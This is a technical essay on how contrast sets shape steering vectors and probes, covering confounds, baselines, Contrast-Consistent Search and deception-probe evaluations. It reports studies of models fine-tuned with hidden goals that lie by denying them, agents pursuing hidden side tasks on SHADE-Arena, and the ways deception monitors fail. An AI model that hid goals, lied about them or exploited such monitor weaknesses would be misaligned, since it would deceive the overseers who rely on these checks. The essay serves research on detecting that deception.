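The simplest steering vector needs only one text in each contrast set. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". Their method, Activation Addition, pads the shorter prompt to the length of the longer one, subtracts position by position, and adds the scaled result to the activations of the user's prompt. A steered model completed "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". On GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to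 over 90%.

A vector made from a single pair also captures accidents of wording. Another of their vectors subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". The words "do not" shift the rest of the negative sentence along, so at one position the subtraction compares "weddings" with "talk".

Contrastive Activation Addition averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the target behaviour. Each pair contains the same question twice, followed once by the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. They recorded the activation at each answer letter, averaged the differences between the two across all pairs, and added the resulting vector at every position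 after the user's prompt.

On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The method worked less well for sycophancy, where the probability was 0.63 without steering and slightly lower whether the vector was added or subtracted.

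### What cancels and what remains

Suppose that feature $k$ of a text, such as a refusal or a particular answer letter, adds a vector $f_k$ to the activation. Let $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ be the shares of positive and negative texts that have the feature. Whatever all the texts have in common cancels, and with enough texts the random noise averages out, which leaves

$$v \approx \sum_k \big(p_k^+ - p_k^-\big)\, f_k.$$

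If every positive text and no negative text has the intended property, that property enters the steering vector with a weight of 1. Each confound enters with a weight equal to its frequency in the positive set minus its frequency in the negative set.

If every example in a dataset ends in the answer letter A or B, and A appears in 70% of positive examples and 30% of negative ones, the steering vector contains 0.4 of the "letter A" direction and −0.4 of the "letter B" direction. Adding the vector then makes the model favour A whatever the question is. Both terms vanish if A appears in half of each set. Collecting more examples with the same imbalance would not help, because a larger sample reduces only the noise.

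A small imbalance can matter if the confound has a large effect on the activations. If the difference between the two answer letters were five times as long as the vector for the behaviour, a 60% to 40% split would contribute as much to the steering vector as the behaviour. This is a realistic worry for multiple-choice data, because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by letter, while they separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

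Balancing removes a confound completely only when features combine additively, as they do in the formula. If a model represents refusal differently in long and short answers, the steering vector may still carry some trace of length even when answer lengths are balanced across the two sets.

### Why the principal component can miss the direction

Representation engineering, another approach from 2023, takes the difference within each pair and finds the direction along which those differences vary most, their first principal component. Im and Li (2025) explain in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* why this can fail. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but the differences do not vary, so they have no first principal component.

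Balanced answer letters produce a less extreme failure. If the behaviour is (1, 0) and the difference between letters A and B is (0, 3), the difference for a pair is (1, 3) when A is the positive answer and (1, −3) when B is. With equal numbers of each, the mean is (1, 0), which is the behaviour alone, but the principal component is (0, 1), the letter direction, because the letters are still the largest source of variation.

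Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours with Llama 2 7B Chat, using the same layer and tuning the strength for each. The mean difference was best on all seven, with an average probability of the intended answer of 71%, compared with 53% for the principal component of the differences and 56% for the weights of a trained classifier. For corrigibility, the positive and negative activations separated clearly along the mean difference but not along the principal component, which was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated them. Im and Li do not say what that component represents, but it is probably the answer letter.

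They also prove that the mean difference is the best constant vector for turning negative activations into positive ones. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h_+ - (h_- + v)\big\rVert^2,$$

because the mean always minimizes the average squared error. But the theorem treats every difference between the sets as wanted. With the 70–30 letters, the "optimal" vector is the one that includes the bias towards A.

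The theorem also does not cover text that already shows the behaviour. On questions that the unsteered model already got right, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the intended answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector, which was much shorter, raised that probability slightly. The classifier also did better than the mean difference on three of the seven behaviours in free-form answers, so the ranking from multiple-choice tests does not fully hold there.

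### When success and the answer label coincide

Some confounds come from how the contrast sets are defined. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) audited a vector meant to repair a reasoning fault in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"), and it answered "entailment" almost every time. It was therefore nearly perfect on problems such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice", but got none of 4,957 contradictions right, including "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

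To build the vector, they took 100 contradiction problems that the model had answered correctly with the help of worked examples and 100 that it had answered wrongly, and subtracted the mean activations at layer 13 of 16. Both sets contained the same type of problem. Yet all the successes ended in the word "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", so the answer label entered the vector with a weight of 1, just like any improvement in reasoning. (The worked examples are a further difference between the sets.)

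When the experimenters applied the vector only to contradiction problems, accuracy reached 100%. Their main test, cross-rule transfer, applies it to problems of the other type, which have the same two labels and which the model already solves. A vector that improved reasoning should not change those answers. On 500 such problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. A vector from the first principal component similarly lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

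The most direct evidence that the vector acts on the label comes from steering the model's reasoning and its label separately. The model writes its reasoning first. Steering only the label token produced full recovery on the contradiction problems, while steering only the reasoning had no effect.

In another control, Yuan and Vlachos reassigned the success and failure labels at random, and the resulting vector still turned "entailment" answers into "contradiction". They attribute this to the same confound, but a random split should give both groups about the same share of each answer label, so the answer label's weight in the vector should be near zero. With 100 texts in each group, chance would typically leave a weight of about 0.07. They then rescaled each vector to a fixed length, which can amplify a weight that small to full strength, so a rescaled vector doesn't show how large the original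 imbalance was.

It is also unclear whether weaker steering would have avoided the damage. The paper's text describes accuracy falling steadily as the strength increases, with no setting that fixes one type of problem without harming the other. But its results table lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at the chosen strength of 1.5.

A vector that only pushes the model towards one label could produce that pattern. Suppose the log-odds of answering "contradiction" are −2 on contradiction problems and −8 on entailment problems, so the model answers "entailment" to both. Adding 5 gives +3 and −3, and both answers are right. Adding 10 gives +8 and +2, and the model answers "contradiction" to both. The model could already tell the two types apart but was too biased towards "entailment". At the right strength, the vector would correct that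 bias without improving the model's reasoning.

Yuan and Vlachos propose three repairs but report no results for any of them. The first is to balance the labels within the successes and failures. This needs entailment problems that the model got wrong, and in their main dataset the model missed only about 30 of 11,427. The second is to remove the label direction $u$ from the vector by projection:

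$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u.$$

If $v$ consists almost entirely of the label direction, removing that direction will leave very little. They did not measure the angle between $v$ and $u$, which would show how much of $v$ would remain. The third repair is to add data that swaps the labels of the problem templates, so that the contrast reflects the logic of the problems instead of the label.

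### The same labels and opposite directions

Even when the answer letters are balanced, the model assigns different probabilities to correct and wrong answers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that this difference accounts for much of what researchers interpret as a direction for correctness or safety. They group all the continuations that lead to the same answer into a "basin", whose mass is their total probability. For multiple-choice questions, they estimate the mass from the scores of the option letters, averaged over different orderings of the options so that no answer benefits from its position.

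Models usually give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a vector made by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones also points towards answers that are already likely under the model. To separate correctness from likelihood, Yu and colleagues built two such vectors from different questions. One used 80 pairs in which the correct answer was much more probable than the wrong one, and the other used 80 pairs in which the wrong answer was much more probable. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on science questions, a test of social bias and a test of safety. In a two-dimensional plot, the two vectors pointed in opposing directions, although both came from subtracting wrong answers from correct ones.

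The confound formula shows what this implies. If $f_c$ is the direction for correctness, $f_m$ the direction for mass, and $g$ the size of the gap in mass, the two vectors are

$$v_{\text{agree}} = f_c + g f_m, \qquad v_{\text{conflict}} = f_c - g f_m.$$

The two vectors can point in opposite directions only if the mass term outweighs the correctness term. A correctness direction could still exist, because the plot shows only the two dimensions, out of thousands, along which the activation differences vary most, and a smaller shared component could lie outside them. If the gaps are equal in size, averaging the two vectors cancels the mass term and leaves $f_c$. Steering with that average would test whether correctness has a usable direction of its own.

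A vector's effect also depends on the questions it is used on. Yu and colleagues applied one fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, to Gemma-3-4B on the bias and safety tests. Steering raised the log-probability of the already more probable answer by a larger amount, whether that answer was correct or wrong. The vector therefore helped least on questions where the model already favoured the wrong answer. This experiment covers one model, but its result resembles one from reinforcement learning, in which the more common of two answers gets the larger update.

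### Opposite, neutral and average baselines

Researchers who want a vector for a trait can subtract texts with the opposite trait, neutral texts, or the average of all their data. The choice changes the vector even when the texts that show the trait stay the same.

Suppose a malicious text adds one unit along a "malice" direction to a model's activations, a kind text adds one unit along a separate "warmth" direction, and a neutral text adds neither. Subtracting the neutral text's activations from the malicious text's gives malice alone, while subtracting the kind text's gives malice minus warmth. Adding this second vector makes the model colder as well as more malicious. Subtracting it to make the model safer also adds warmth, even if the model already had enough. The two baselines give the same direction only if the trait and its opposite lie on one line through neutral text.

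Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in July 2025. According to Lambert, the method starts from a written description of a trait, automatically generates responses with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Later users differ on what "without the trait" should mean. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists system prompts for an "evil" vector and labels the baseline prompts "neutral", but these instruct the model to be ethical and helpful and to prioritize kindness, so the baseline is closer to the opposite of evil.

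The prompts on the positive side also narrow the trait that the vector captures. The "evil" prompts in that list call for cruelty, manipulation and suffering, and none mentions wounded pride or misguided ideals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) classified the kinds of evil that steered models expressed and found that threatened egotism and idealism were rare. The paper attributes their rarity partly to the prompts used to extract the vector.

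Some properties have no natural opposite. What would be the opposite of a fantasy story? Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, addressed this by subtracting the mean activation on a sample of general text. They write the activation on text $i$ from the target set as

$$h_i = \alpha_i f + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is the target behaviour, $\alpha_i$ its strength in that text, $b$ a large offset that all activations share, and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves $b$. The mean on general text is roughly $b$, so subtracting it isolates the behaviour.

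They checked this on GPT-2 XL by listing the tokens that each vector favoured most.

| Vector | Fantasy | Science fiction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the genre alone | unthinkable, enormous, massive | unthinkable, enormous, massive | unthinkable, enormous, massive |
| Mean of the genre minus general mean | enchanted, mystical, magical | humankind, humanity, mankind | victorious, triumph, cheering |

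Without a baseline, the offset obscured the genre. Another test averaged activations on examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J-6B so that it would perform the task without examples. Subtracting the general mean raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, though it did not help at every layer. An opposite or neutral baseline also removes the shared offset, because $b$ appears on both sides of the subtraction.

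Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used the mean of their whole dataset to isolate behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. The dataset included the backtracking passages themselves, which does little harm. If they make up a share $q$ of the data, with mean $T$, and the rest has mean $R$, then

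$$T - \big[qT + (1-q)R\big] = (1-q)(T - R).$$

Subtracting only the rest would have given the same direction, and they rescaled the vectors anyway. A greater concern is that the vector also includes whatever tends to accompany backtracking, such as a late position in the response or the word "wait". Adding the vector increased backtracking on new problems and subtracting it reduced backtracking, but a vector that included these confounds could have the same effects.

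These studies do not settle which baseline is best. Jorgensen and colleagues found that subtracting the general mean from the mean of a set of loving texts reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Small more than the love-minus-hate pair did. But the target texts changed along with the baseline, and their comparison of targets shows that this choice also affects the result. A vector built from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, while one built from the loving texts reduced toxicity and made the text more positive.

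### Does a wider gap make a better vector?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether it helps to choose contrast sets that are as far apart as possible. They used 50 behaviours, including double spacing, psychopathy and impersonating Marie Curie. For each, they wrote five prompts that asked for the behaviour and five that asked for opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined them with 20 questions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the answers showed the behaviour.

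Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the two sets did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045, $p = 0.756$). With so few behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a modest relationship is still possible. The paper also describes the measure of separation in two ways, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the texts show the trait.

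The confound formula gives a reason to expect a weak relationship if the measure is the difference in activations. Confounds add to a vector's length, so two sets can be far apart because they differ in tone or format. Noise also adds to the length. In the same experiments, larger datasets produced smaller differences between the sets but better steering, as we would expect if the extra examples removed noise.

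When Yu and colleagues varied only the gap in mass between correct and wrong answers, larger gaps did produce longer vectors with stronger effects. The two findings are compatible because a vector's length can be informative when the same kind of contrast varies in size, even if it is uninformative across contrasts as different as punctuation and personality.

On personality traits, steering scored an average of 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. On public figures, steering averaged only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can bring out dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. The baseline may also explain part of the poor result on public figures. Introversion is a clear opposite for extraversion, but Marie Curie has no opposite, so her examples and their contrast set probably differed in many more irrelevant ways.

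### Another model as the baseline

A researcher can also keep the text the same and change the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original on identical text and subtracted the original's activations. The text's topic, length and style are then no longer confounds, and the remaining difference comes from fine-tuning. DPO's implicit reward similarly compares two models on one response, using log-probabilities instead of activations.

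They studied 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, each deliberately given a known quirk through narrow fine-tuning. They trained 20 themselves on invented documents containing false facts. The others came from earlier work and included some that gave risky financial advice and one that expressed a love of cats after training only on sequences of numbers. For each model, they averaged the activation difference at the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. To examine this average, they found the tokens it corresponded to and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation.

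The differences reflected the fine-tuning data even though the web texts were unrelated to it. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to that data. For the cat-loving model, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like a cake recipe.

To measure how informative the results were, they gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models and got most of the details right for 30%. The figures were 39% and 1% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences.

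Much of this signal appears to be an artefact of narrow training data. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by setting the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the difference to its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On unrelated web text, they got better in the Qwen and Llama models, as we would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing its activations along other directions was also disruptive.

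Changing the training data led to the same conclusion. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, but less well, especially Llama. The traces therefore came largely from the fine-tuning documents being so similar to one another, and a model can acquire new beliefs without such a conspicuous shift.

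Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, left few or no detectable traces. When the experimenters used the pretrained model as the baseline instead of the chat model, the difference included the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent identified the narrow topic about equally well. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would expose an unwanted trait learned in ordinary, varied training.

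## What does a probe take from the cases it is compared against?

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. If all the deceptive examples in the probe's training data come from role-play and all the honest ones are plain facts, the probe can classify every example correctly by detecting role-play.

### How both classes set the direction

A linear probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability, $p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Researchers usually fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which raises the log-probability of the correct labels. Each gradient step moves $w$ along

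$$\sum_{i \in +} (1 - p_i)\, h_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in -} p_j\, h_j.$$

If the probe's parameters start at zero, every $p$ is initially 0.5, so with classes of equal size the first training step points along the difference of means, as a steering vector does. Later steps give more weight to the cases the probe still gets wrong.

The probe's final direction can be very different from the difference of means. Suppose one activation coordinate tracks deception and another tracks formality. In the training data, deceptive answers average 2 units higher than honest ones on the first coordinate and 1 unit higher on the second, so the difference of means is (2, 1). If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best logistic direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. When the coordinates vary independently within each class,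 this formula divides each coordinate's gap by its variance.

The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every deceptive case scores lower than every honest one. Deception has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the last column, deceptive answers are 1 unit less formal than honest ones.

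| Spread of formality | Method | Direction | AUROC, same kind of data | AUROC, formality reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Difference of means | (2, 1) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | Logistic regression | (2, 4) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Difference of means | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Logistic regression | (2, 0.25) | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Logistic regression relies on formality when formality separates the training cases cleanly, and barely uses it when formality is noisy. Neither method is safer in general. In the first two rows, the probe that fails completely on the reversed data also has the higher score on data like its training set, so an ordinary held-out test would rank it higher.

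*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two classes from the direction in which an activation would have to move to change class. The two directions are the same only when the probed property is uncorrelated with other features, which is one reason a good probe can make a poor steering vector.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

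People cannot label examples reliably when they do not know the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which tries to find a direction for truth without labels. CCS writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and once answered "No" ($x^-$). One version is true and the other false, but CCS is given no information about which is which.

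The two versions also differ in their last word. To remove the effect of that word, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" versions. Suppose the activations in pair $i$ differ by $u + s_i v$, where $u$ is the effect of the word, $v$ is the effect of truth, and $s_i$ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. If "Yes" is correct in half the pairs, the average difference is $u$, so subtracting the means leaves $s_i v$.

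The steering data balanced the answer letters, so the mean difference kept the behaviour and cancelled the letters. Here, the word "Yes" is always on the positive side, so the mean difference includes the effect of that word, and truth is in the variation that remains after the mean is subtracted.

CCS then trains a probe $p$ on the normalized activations to minimize, averaged over pairs,

$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

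The first term, for consistency, requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the experimenters added questions with wrong answers to the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model stayed above 82%.

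### Why the loss does not single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $g(q)$ be such a property, with values 0 and 1. Suppose the probe outputs $g(q)$ on the "Yes" version of a question and $1 - g(q)$ on the "No" version. The two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it.

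Training a probe on contrast pairs can find a feature other than truth that also flips between the two sides. In one experiment, researchers added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to movie reviews before asking for the sentiment. Exactly one answer in each pair agrees with Alice, so agreement with her flips between the two answers just as truth does. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

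In another test, each prompt ended in a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". Many CCS runs learned to tell the two words apart perfectly, and accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. The word is the same on both sides of a pair, so the probe must have used some interaction between the word and the answer. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant to both distractions, though repeating Alice's opinion several times overcame its resistance.

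Later work has largely settled the question. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each term of the CCS loss separately, using five datasets where CCS works well. The confidence term alone gave 81–100% accuracy, and the consistency term alone only 60–70%. The consistency term, which encodes the logic of negation, therefore contributes less than the confidence term, which was supposed to prevent a trivial solution. They show that the confidence term moves the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, and truth is often one of these when the pairs are well made.

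CCS is close to chance on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The most contrastive direction there tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that the normalization removes the most prominent difference but does not ensure that the next one reflects knowledge.

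### Honest examples in deception probes

Recent deception probes use labels that specify which examples count as deceptive but not what distinguishes them from the honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced an influential design in February 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), both classes contain the same true statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". In one class, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive person. The probe reads every token of the statement except the last five, so it stops before the point where the statement turns out to be true or false.

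The honest examples use the same text as the deceptive ones, under a different instruction. The two classes therefore match exactly in topic, length and style, but still differ in everything that follows from the instruction, including the persona and the word "deceptive". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses this design and excludes the system prompt's tokens because they contain the label. The later tokens must still carry information from the prompt, or the probe would have nothing to learn.

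The original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues applied the design to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets, where the average AUROC was 0.689. On one set of lies told under pressure, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. Across 2,000 variants they then trained, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, regardless of content. But the same facts appear on both sides of every pair and cancel out, so the choice of facts should matter little whatever the probe detects.

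In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not. Matching the prompts to the type of deception raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers picked the best prompts after seeing the results. A single prompt pair chosen on separate data reached 0.721.

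### When truth and obedience come apart

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared probes that differ mainly in their training examples in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions as itself and as personas such as a flat-earther, and counted the personas' false answers as lies. In the first test, each answer followed its own system prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt.

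A third test separated truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The first three rows of the table show probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the last shows von Klinski and colleagues' own.

| Training contrast | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
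|---|---|---|---|
| Same true facts, dishonest or honest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play in which a character deceives or tells the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Dishonest or truthful replies in one context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| False or true facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| False or true facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

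The instructed-pair probe drops below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the label. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to obedience, because answering truthfully means disobeying the persona's prompt. The probes in the fourth and fifth rows complicate this explanation, because they fail the obedience test badly but still work under the persona prompt, where answering truthfully also means disobeying. It may matter more that their training data used the same prompt for both classes.

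The last probe's training data includes questions where the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so the model can't both obey and tell the truth. The probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising because it trained on similar conflicts. Its score on personas, which it never saw in training, is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 under the persona prompt.

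*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the problem in a game where the prompt states a secret bit and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot separate them. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must sum to one.

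After Gemma 2 9B was trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. So a score far below chance is not evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the bit, that probe may be reading a copy the model retained from the prompt.

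More varied training data has helped in less artificial settings too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, transferred well to one another. They were close to chance when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a shared direction existed, but the narrower comparisons had not identified it. (Yu and colleagues' answer-basin study found a similar dependence on how the labels relate to answer probability.)

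### Setting the threshold on ordinary text

AUROC needs no threshold, but a monitor needs one to flag responses, and ordinary text can serve as a further comparison class for setting it. Suppose the probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, with a mean of 0 for ordinary responses and 4 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary responses and 95% of deceptive ones. If honest role-play has a mean score of 2, the same threshold flags 37% of it. The AUROC for detecting deceptive responses is 0.998 against ordinary text and 0.92 against honest role-play.

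Natarajan and colleagues put their probes on a common scale by subtracting each one's median score on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. This moves the zero point without changing how a probe ranks responses, so a probe that scores fiction above real deception will still do so. Their standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A false-positive rate is useful only if it is measured on text that includes the kinds of honest text the probe will be used on.

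In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead subtract a baseline for each response. They ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This removes the effect of anything in the context that raises both scores equally.

Much of the training data is also balanced in a way that CCS pairs are not. In these conversations, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question about its accuracy, which is answered "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one. Neither the first answer nor the final word predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to use the relation between them.

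### Control tasks, random directions and text-only classifiers

Hollinsworth and colleagues' strongest probe is a small transformer, and a probe that flexible might learn the task itself from almost any activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe they used on the real task to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

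For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task with random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could memorize words much more easily. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Activations contain the word's identity, which is all the control task requires.

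High selectivity makes memorization a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a confound. A probe that detects formality instead of deception would also have high selectivity, because formality is present in the activations. A control aimed at a particular confound can test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts which hidden states from a model's reasoning can restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

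One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.263 on the Qwen model and 0.284 on the Llama model. A deception study could similarly shuffle labels among responses that share a system prompt, provided that each prompt has both honest and deceptive responses. The instructed-pair design doesn't meet this condition because the prompt determines the label.

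Comparing a probe with a random direction shows whether the evaluation is too lenient. CCS does not determine which side of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues report the more accurate of the two options. Under that rule, a probe that guessed at random on 100 test questions would average about 54%. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used untrained probes as a baseline. Steering experiments need the same check. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), random vectors at the same strength as the deception vectors flipped 35% of responses on average, so only flips beyond that rate count as evidence for the deception direction.

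Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the activations add anything to what the model wrote. On SHADE-Arena, where agents pursue hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes need far less compute, but such a small gap is weak evidence that they detect something missing from the text.

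Another of their tests compares two models fine-tuned to have different hidden goals. Both deny having one particular goal, which is a lie for one and true for the other. With the reasoning removed, no classifier that reads only the transcripts could tell the two models apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. Differences left by the fine-tuning could contribute to this result, although the probe's training data did not come from these models. In a related test, probes separated transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with AUROCs of up to 0.997. A model trained on text about a goal without adopting it would be a useful further comparison, since a probe that responds only to familiarity with the goal would also flag that model's honest denials.
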